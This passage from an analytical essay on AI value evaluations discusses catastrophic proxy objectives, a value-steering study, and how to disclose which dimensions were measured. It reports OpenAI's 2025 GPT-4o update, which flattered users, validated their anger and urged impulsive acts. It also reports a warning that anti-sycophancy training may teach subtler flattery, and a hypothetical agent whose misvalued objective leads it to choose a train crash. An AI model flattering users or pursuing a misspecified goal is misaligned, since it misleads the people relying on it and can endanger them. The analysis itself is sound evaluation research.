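Including every attribute in the objective does not fully solve the problem either. Neth (2026) criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for considering only proxies that ignore some attributes entirely, when a proxy can also cover them all in a simplified way. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, study several kinds of imperfect proxy, including some that depend on every attribute. In their simplest setting, the world has a finite number of states, each with a value between 0 and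 1, and the agent's values may differ from people's on at most a share β of the states. They call a proxy *catastrophic* if optimising it ever more strongly drives expected human value to its lowest possible level, whatever the starting point and optimisation method.

If people consider no state perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic proxy exists whenever β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, so one wrong value can be enough. Cross and colleagues give the example of an agent that controls two railway switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, the last of which causes a crash. An agent that agrees on the first three but values the crash at 1 will choose the crash.

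Although such a proxy exists, not every imperfect proxy is catastrophic. Suppose that one of the four railway values, picked at random, is replaced with a random number between 0 and 1. The agent would still choose the best setting 75 per cent of the time and would cause a crash 2.5 per cent of the time. Errors in training are not random, so these figures are a poor guide to real systems, but they illustrate that a catastrophe can be possible without being likely. Cross and colleagues recommend limiting how hard an agent optimises. A *quantilizer*, for example, picks at random from the best few per cent of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one.

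### Measuring what happens to the other values

The theorems concern idealised agents. In *Value Alignment Tax*, Chen and Shen (2026) tested four language models: DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the small Qwen3-4B. They measured how 56 values shifted when they pushed a model towards or away from one broader value, and grouped the 56 into Schwartz's ten basic values.

Each test item describes a social situation and an action that supports or violates a value. The models rated each action from 1 to 5, and Chen and Shen converted the ratings into a score from −1 to 1 for each value. They then steered the models to endorse security more, or power, stimulation or hedonism less. They steered all four models by putting two, four or eight examples in the prompt. They also trained Qwen with two methods, including DPO, which learns from pairs of answers.

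Two of their measures concern average changes:

gain on the target = average score after steering − average score before

relative shift of another value = its average change / size of the gain on the target

The "tax" itself measures something else, namely whether values move together. For each pair of values, Chen and Shen calculate the rank correlation between their shifts across scenarios. The system-level tax is

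√(sum of all squared correlations) / √(number of values)

Across the 48 combinations of model, target and number of examples, this tax ranged from 0.09 to 0.15. Chen and Shen conclude that similar gains can come with quite different taxes. For example, two stages of DPO training had gains of 0.105 and 0.109 but taxes of 0.134 and 0.158. They also found that conformity, tradition and security were often among the values most entangled with the others.

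Chen and Shen's "tax" counts any unintended co-movement, even when it is welcome, so a higher tax doesn't always mean a loss. For example, the tax would go up if training a model to be honest also made it more candid about doubt. The tax can also miss a loss. If fairness fell by the same amount in every scenario, its shift wouldn't vary with anything, and the correlations would not reveal the fall. The relative shift is more useful for someone worried about an omitted dimension.

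The size of the tax is also hard to interpret. Every value correlates perfectly with itself, so the formula as printed would give at least 1 if it included those ten correlations (√10 / √10). The reported taxes are far lower, so the calculation must have left them out or differed in some other way. If leaving them out was the only change, a tax of 0.12 means that two different values typically correlate at 0.04. If the calculation also averaged over the 90 remaining entries, the typical correlation is 0.12. Chen and Shen's published code should show which convention they used, which readers need to know before calling the tax large or small.

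Some of the tax may also be chance. The dataset's 29,568 items come from 264 scenarios, each with a supporting and a violating action for all 56 values, and about 80 of the scenarios are in the test set. Across 80 scenarios, unrelated shifts would typically correlate at about 0.11, positively or negatively. If the study instead treated each of the 9,002 test items as a separate observation, chance would account for only about 0.01. The tax also hardly varied with how well the steering worked. It was 0.13 for Gemini, which had a gain of 0.83, and 0.14 for GPT-4o-mini, which had a gain of 0.05. Shuffling the scenarios separately for each value and recalculating the tax would show how much of it is noise. Until then, the study supports measuring non-target values more strongly than it supports a specific estimate of how much steering harms them.

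### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described a model that passed its release tests but failed on a quality they didn't cover. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model *sycophantic*, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

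OpenAI published two accounts within a week of the release. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and had also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Adding other signals was enough to reduce the weight on frankness, without anyone having to decide on it.

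| Check before release | What OpenAI found |
|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed sets of prompts, covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and usefulness | Generally good results |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
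| Release evaluation for sycophancy | None |

OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o, and researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but none of that work had become part of the release process. The user trial couldn't make up for this omission, because a thumbs-up is an overall judgement and doesn't show whether the user liked the answer's accuracy or its flattery.

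The model had good scores, but testers were uneasy about it. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison thought the company's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting automated evaluations and user trials over its testers. A sycophancy score might have made the testers' concern harder to dismiss, but only if OpenAI had been willing to delay a popular model because of it.

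The company changed the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version of the model. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, to let problems such as deception and unreliability block a release even when user trials look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing.

This case shows that a developer can run a wide range of tests and still miss a serious fault in a quality they don't cover. It doesn't show how often that happens, since companies seldom publish post-mortems of uneventful releases. The cause is also unclear, because the update combined several changes, OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account includes the update's test scores. People noticed the problem within days and OpenAI changed course, much as in the advice to update the proxy, so the loss was limited, unlike the loss in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's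 second theorem. Many users had already used the faulty model by then.

### What later system cards report

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), which describes the model's safety tests, includes results on sycophancy. On a fixed set of conversations, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's main model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, the main model gave sycophantic answers 69 per cent less often than GPT-4o to free users and 75 per cent less often to paying users.

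OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so sycophancy was no longer a held-out dimension. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that the improvement is large but warns that training against visible sycophancy may eventually teach models a subtler kind. The trials with real users are somewhat reassuring because they didn't rely on a fixed set of prompts, but they would be less so if the scoring method recognised only the obvious flattery that training had removed. A better check would be to have people who didn't help design the reward rate a sample of answers.

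Some later cards give sycophancy less prominence. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the August card for ChatGPT's new default models, has no section on it. It does report emotional reliance, a related but different problem, since a model can discourage dependence and still praise a bad business plan. The model safety and health sections of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also report emotional reliance but have no heading for sycophancy. OpenAI may still run the tests it promised in 2025, but readers can't use the August card to compare the new models with GPT-5 on sycophancy.

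At least one of Anthropic's system cards has a separate section on sycophancy, and the company has also measured it in real use. Willison (2026) quotes its finding that Claude was sycophantic in 9 per cent of conversations in which people sought personal guidance, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. One average may therefore not be enough, since a developer that had tested sycophancy mainly on other topics could have missed the topics on which it was most common. ThePrint reports that Anthropic used the findings to improve the training of later models, including Opus 4.7.

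A developer that measures a dimension must also decide what to do when two tests of it disagree. In the August 2026 card, 90.1 per cent of the larger new model's messages in simulated conversations about self-harm complied with policy, significantly below its predecessor's 96.7 per cent. Trials with real users showed no increase in bad answers. OpenAI released the model and said it would investigate the discrepancy. As in 2025, it gave a reassuring trial more weight than a worrying signal, but this time the signal was a score on a named dimension, which the company published on the day of release.

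## What to disclose about the choice of dimensions

In its August 2026 card, OpenAI named the dimension that had worsened and published both scores, so readers could question the decision to release the model. But readers can't learn from scores which values an evaluator considered and dropped, or whether anyone had seen results before drawing up the list, so the evaluator has to disclose those facts separately.

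### What to report, and why

A report that compares AI systems on human values should contain eleven items:

1. The claim, in one sentence. A missing value matters only in relation to a claim, so readers can't look for omitted dimensions without one.
2. The candidate values and where each came from. If they all came from the developer's own principles, readers know that nobody asked users.
3. The chosen dimensions, in the exact words that raters saw. Evaluators use words like "honest" in different senses.
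4. The excluded values, each with a reason. Leaving out an irrelevant value does no harm to the claim, but leaving out a relevant one for lack of money does.
5. Who chose. Developers have an interest in dimensions on which their product does well.
6. When they chose, relative to pilots and internal tests as well as the main study. A dated plan proves little if the people who wrote it had already seen similar results.
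7. Scores, margins of error, ties and "could not judge" answers for every measured dimension. Readers need the full set to see the losses, and to tell a real tie from a question that raters couldn't answer.
8. The weights, even if they are equal. Readers who disagree can then recalculate the result.
9. The sensitivity tests, including any that changed the winner. A buyer with unusual priorities may care most about those.
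10. Whether a developer trained either system on these dimensions, or used them to pick the version to release. If so, a high score is weaker evidence about qualities that nobody measured.
11. What the results don't support. The evaluator knows the gaps better than any reader will.

The name of a dimension is the weakest evidence of what raters judged. The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS), a form for documenting human evaluations of language systems, has researchers match their own term to a standard list of qualities. In *HEDS 3.0*, Belz and Thomson (2025) tell researchers to base the match first on the question raters answered, then on anything else shown on the screen, then on the definition and training, and only last on the name. A paper that reports a result for "honesty" without quoting the question therefore omits the best evidence of what raters judged.

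The claim should also identify the whole system, because one model can behave differently in two products. Vishwarupe and colleagues imagine two medical tools built on the same model. When asked about a drug interaction, one answers at once and the other first asks about the patient's history, medicines and allergies. A test of the model alone can't distinguish the two tools, so the report has to describe the instructions, search tools and interface that the evaluators used.

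### What 445 benchmark papers reported

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) checked how often researchers provide some of this information. They searched the proceedings of six leading conferences, mostly from 2020 to 2024, and found 2,189 papers that mentioned benchmarks and language models. A language model screened out clearly irrelevant papers, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.

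| Finding | Share of papers (%) |
|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78.2 |
| Described it as a combination of several parts | 61.2 |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4 |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0 |

Of the definitions, 47.8 per cent were contested, so only about 41 per cent of all benchmarks had a widely agreed definition (0.782 × 0.522). Alignment benchmarks made up 8.1 per cent of the sample, and Bean and colleagues give harmlessness as a typical example of a contested target. Researchers can hardly avoid contested definitions when they measure values, but they can say which definition they chose. The lack of statistical checks is harder to excuse. Five papers in six compared models without checking whether the differences could be due to chance, although better tools keep appearing. For example, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey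 and colleagues (2026) describe statistical models that estimate uncertainty along with the difficulty of each test item.

These percentages are approximate. Two experts each reviewed 46 of the papers, and their agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The sample leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review. Only 13 per cent of the papers used human ratings, so the review provides little evidence about human evaluation.

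Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations, each with a checklist:

- define what the benchmark measures
- keep other skills from affecting the score
- choose representative test items
- acknowledge the limits of reused data
- prepare for contamination, which happens when test items end up in a model's training data
- compare models statistically
- analyse the errors
- justify the benchmark's validity

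Two items on the first checklist directly concern selection. Designers should "acknowledge any excluded aspects", and if the quality has several parts, they should measure each one separately. Bean and colleagues apply the checklists to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They consider it generally valid for school mathematics but want more clarity where people treat the scores as evidence of logical reasoning. Because the problems also test reading comprehension, Bean and colleagues suggest assessing how much each skill contributes. An evaluator who averages honesty and politeness into "trustworthiness" has the same problem and can likewise assess how much each contributes.

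### Existing forms and their gaps

The Human Evaluation Datasheet (HEDS) is the most thorough form for human ratings. Version 1.0 (Shimorina and Belz, 2021) already included a question about preregistration, and the current version appeared in 2025. For each quality that raters judge, researchers enter its name and definition, the verbatim question, the scale, how answers are converted to scores, the significance test and the agreement between raters. Belz and Thomson say that many papers give only the number of raters and the names of the qualities before a table of averages, so a completed form would be a large improvement. But HEDS has no question about why researchers chose those qualities, which others they considered, or how they weighted one against another.

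*Eval Factsheets* (Bordes, Ross and colleagues, 2025) presents a shorter form from the technology company Meta, with 27 questions about who made an evaluation, what it measures, its data, its method and its reliability. One sample card covers MT-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 judges conversations. The card lists coherence, instruction following and keeping track of context as the abilities tested, and includes a warning that the benchmark is unsuitable for assessing safety because it doesn't test for harmful answers. The card doesn't explain whether the designers considered testing safety or why they left it out.

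Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a six-row "alignment profile" to go with a paper's main result. The rows are:

- the level of the claim, which can concern a model, its responses, its interactions with users or its use in a real setting
- how developers trained the model, and its headline scores
- results on the eight qualities of interaction from their audit of benchmarks
- the instructions and tools around the model
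- the users, tasks and oversight
- the scope of the claim

Evaluators can answer "not measured", which makes omissions easy to see, but only for the eight qualities on the list. Honesty and fairness are not among them, so an evaluator could complete the profile truthfully without mentioning either.

| Information about selection | HEDS 3.0 | Eval Factsheets | Alignment profile | Bean and colleagues' checklists |
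|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact question put to raters | Yes | Not specifically | No | No |
| Values left out | No | Only as known limitations | Only from its list of eight | Yes |
| Reason for each omission | No | No | No | Not directly |
| When the evaluator chose | Whether the design is preregistered | Release date only | No | No |
| Training on the measured values | No | Contamination only | Training method only | Contamination only |

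Wu and Bodhwani suggest that researchers studying pluralistic alignment should, at a minimum, state their objective, whose judgments count, how they collected those judgments and which metric tests the claim. This standard covers the choice of raters well but omits the choice of values.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released draft guidance, AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It does not seem to have published a final version. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and limits them to automated benchmarks, which excludes human ratings. The first of the draft's three groups of practices covers setting objectives and choosing benchmarks.

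A newer NIST draft comes closer to addressing the choice of dimensions. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method for organisations to build their own tests around "measurement concepts of interest". By contrast, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes building evaluations and interpreting results from its best-practice document.

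An evaluator can combine these forms by using HEDS for the ratings and adding a page of notes on the candidate dimensions, the exclusions, the people who chose the dimensions, the weights and the training.

### A model disclosure for systems A and B

Suppose A's developer ran the earlier comparison of systems A and B, with three raters for each of 400 conversations, and every rater saw both systems. The average scores are the same as before, and the other details are also invented.

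| Dimension | A | B | A minus B, with 95% margin | Same rating for both (%) | Could not judge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 4.4 | 4.0 | +0.4 ± 0.1 | 31 | 2 |
| Clarity | 4.2 | 4.0 | +0.2 ± 0.1 | 45 | 1 |
| Politeness | 4.3 | 4.0 | +0.3 ± 0.1 | 40 | 1 |
| Honesty | 3.0 | 4.0 | −1.0 ± 0.1 | 22 | 12 |
| Fairness | 3.2 | 4.0 | −0.8 ± 0.2 | 48 | 35 |

The rest of the disclosure fits in a second table:

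| Item | Disclosure |
|---|---|
| Claim | In short English conversations about everyday problems, users rated A higher on helpfulness, clarity and politeness, and B higher on honesty and fairness |
| Candidates | Helpfulness, honesty and safety came from the developer's principles; clarity, politeness, warmth and privacy from a panel of 12 users; fairness and respect for users' choices from published lists |
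| Wording | For honesty: "How honest was the assistant, including about what it did not know?" The appendix has all five questions |
| Excluded, though relevant | Safety, which needs prompts designed to provoke harm; privacy, which raters can't observe; respect for choices, which half the pilot raters couldn't judge |
| Merged | Warmth with politeness, because pilot raters scored them alike even on answers written to differ |
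| Who chose | Three employees of A's developer, after meeting the panel |
| When | They registered the plan a week before the first rating, but had already seen internal honesty scores for A |
| Weights | Equal, for lack of a good reason to prefer others |
| Sensitivity | B leads by 0.18 overall. A leads if honesty and fairness together carry less than a quarter of the weight, divided equally within each group. Without honesty, the two are too close to separate |
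| Training | The developer rewarded A for helpfulness and politeness. It does not know how B's developer trained B |
| Limits | The results don't cover safety, privacy, other languages or long conversations, and don't show which system is better aligned in general |

Some of these entries are awkward for the developer, but they help readers weigh the result. The employees included honesty even though they knew A had done badly on it, which makes the comparison more credible. A's leads on helpfulness and politeness deserve more caution, because the developer had trained A for both. More than a third of raters couldn't judge fairness, so B's lead on it may apply only to conversations where fairness was at stake.

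### The headline, the abstract and the appendix

The developer's marketing team might want to announce that "A is better aligned", since A won on three dimensions out of five. The data support a different headline:

> Users rate A more helpful, clear and polite, but B more honest and fair

This version includes who the judges were, which qualities they rated, and the losses. Without the part after the comma, it would still be true, but it would be selective reporting. If the evaluators had measured only the first three dimensions, an accurate headline would be "Users rate A more helpful, clear and polite; honesty and fairness untested".

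Vishwarupe and colleagues recommend replacing "model M is aligned" with a statement of how the model scored, on which dimensions, with which tools around it and in what setting. That is too much for a headline but about right for an abstract:

> Users compared models A and B in 400 short English conversations about everyday problems. They rated A higher on helpfulness, clarity and politeness, and B higher on honesty and fairness. With equal weights, B led by 0.18 points out of 5, but A would lead if honesty and fairness together made up less than a quarter of the total weight. The study did not measure safety or privacy. A's developer, which had trained A for helpfulness and politeness, ran the study.

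The abstract should include any fact that would change a reader's choice between the systems, such as an omission that could reverse the result, even if an appendix explains the omission. The main text should include the table of scores and the reasons for leaving out relevant values. The full questionnaire, the remaining candidate dimensions, the rater instructions and the detailed sensitivity tests can go in an appendix.

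### The cost of disclosure

Detailed forms take a lot of work. The 2022 version of HEDS has 29 questions about the experiment and 17 more for each dimension, so a study of five dimensions needs 114 answers and a study of twelve needs 233. Shimorina and Belz (2022) report in *The Human Evaluation Datasheet* that early users found most of the form straightforward but still a considerable burden. They add that researchers have little incentive to complete it, since it mainly benefits later research. Researchers filled in the first version for a shared project on reproducing evaluations, but only three times outside it. Belz and Thomson reply that the effort falls substantially with each use.

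Such a form also slightly discourages honesty, because an evaluator who drops a dimension without disclosing it has 17 fewer questions to answer. Evaluators would be less tempted to do this if they only had to give a short entry for every dimension that raters judged, and details for those that support the claim.

Recording the choice of dimensions takes much less work than completing the whole form. The health service's twelve candidates and the reasons for keeping or dropping them fit in a table of twelve rows, and the designer had to make those decisions anyway. The task becomes laborious mainly when someone tries to reconstruct the reasons months later. A team running a small internal test could record only the claim, the dimensions and the relevant omissions, and provide the full list only for results that it publishes or uses to sell a product.

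### Keeping disclosures accurate

Evaluators may also fill in a form without thinking, and requiring disclosure may change little unless somebody checks the answers. In the COMPare project's sample, leading medical journals published trials with switched outcomes even though anyone could have compared the papers with the public registers.

A completed form can also be wrong. The sample card for MT-Bench, meant to show how to complete the form, gives the benchmark's size as 80 questions and warns that models might memorise them, but it also describes the benchmark as a continuously updated arena. That description fits Chatbot Arena, a different evaluation from the same researchers.

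Evaluators can make their disclosures easier to check by being specific. Anyone with a copy of the questionnaire can check the statement "Raters answered seven questions, and this table reports all seven", whereas "We considered a wide range of values" can hardly be false and so tells readers almost nothing. Bean and colleagues recommend publishing the checklist as an appendix and explaining every skipped item, which gives reviewers something specific to question. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept that evaluators may answer "not measured" strategically. They point out that a paper that does so throughout but still claims alignment in real use contradicts itself, though a reviewer still has to notice the contradiction.

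### Training to the test and trade secrets

Developers can train their systems on any dimension that an evaluator publishes. Training for honesty may produce a more honest chatbot, but it carries the risks of any proxy objective. Bean and colleagues warn that researchers who keep trying to improve on a popular benchmark can end up with methods suited specifically to it, even when they act in good faith.

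An evaluator can reduce the risk by publishing the dimensions and definitions but keeping some of the prompts private. Bordes and colleagues suggest documenting how large a private test set is, whether it resembles the public one, who has access and how often it changes. Readers can then judge the test without seeing the questions. Keeping an entire held-out dimension secret is harder to reconcile with disclosure. The evaluator can write its definition in advance, deposit a dated copy with an outside body, and publish it with the results, but will then need a new one for the next round.

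Companies may have good reasons to keep prompts, training data or unreleased products confidential. They seldom have good reasons to withhold the names of the values they tested, which would reveal little to a competitor. A company is more likely to fear publishing a bad score, which is the information a buyer needs most. If a company won't publish every result, it can at least state how many dimensions it measured and how many it is withholding, and let an outside auditor confirm the count. A buyer who learns that a company measured ten dimensions and reported seven should ask about the other three.

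Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that clicks, repeat visits and completed tasks, which some companies may say they already monitor, show whether a system meets the company's goals but can miss whether it helps users check its answers. OpenAI released a sycophantic update to GPT-4o in 2025 partly because users had approved of it, which supports their argument.

### Questions for a reader who has only the paper

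Most readers have no access to the questionnaire, the plan or the data. They can still learn a good deal by asking these questions in order:

1. What do the title and abstract claim, and which values would a system need to have for the claim to be true?
2. Which of those values have a score in the results? If important ones are missing, the paper supports a narrower claim at best. The first version of VAL-Bench fails here, because its title referred to value alignment but its scores measured consistency.
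3. What exactly did raters or judges have to answer? If the paper doesn't quote the questions, a reader should treat the names of the dimensions as rough labels.
4. Do the methods mention any dimension that has no result? If so, the authors may have dropped it after seeing the scores.
5. Could the missing values reverse the result? The omission formula gives the lead that the trailing system would need on them. With six equally important values measured, two missing and a reported lead of 0.1, just over 0.3 is enough.
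6. Who ran the evaluation, and did they build, train or sell one of the systems? If the paper doesn't say, the reader can ask the authors, along with any question above that the paper left open.
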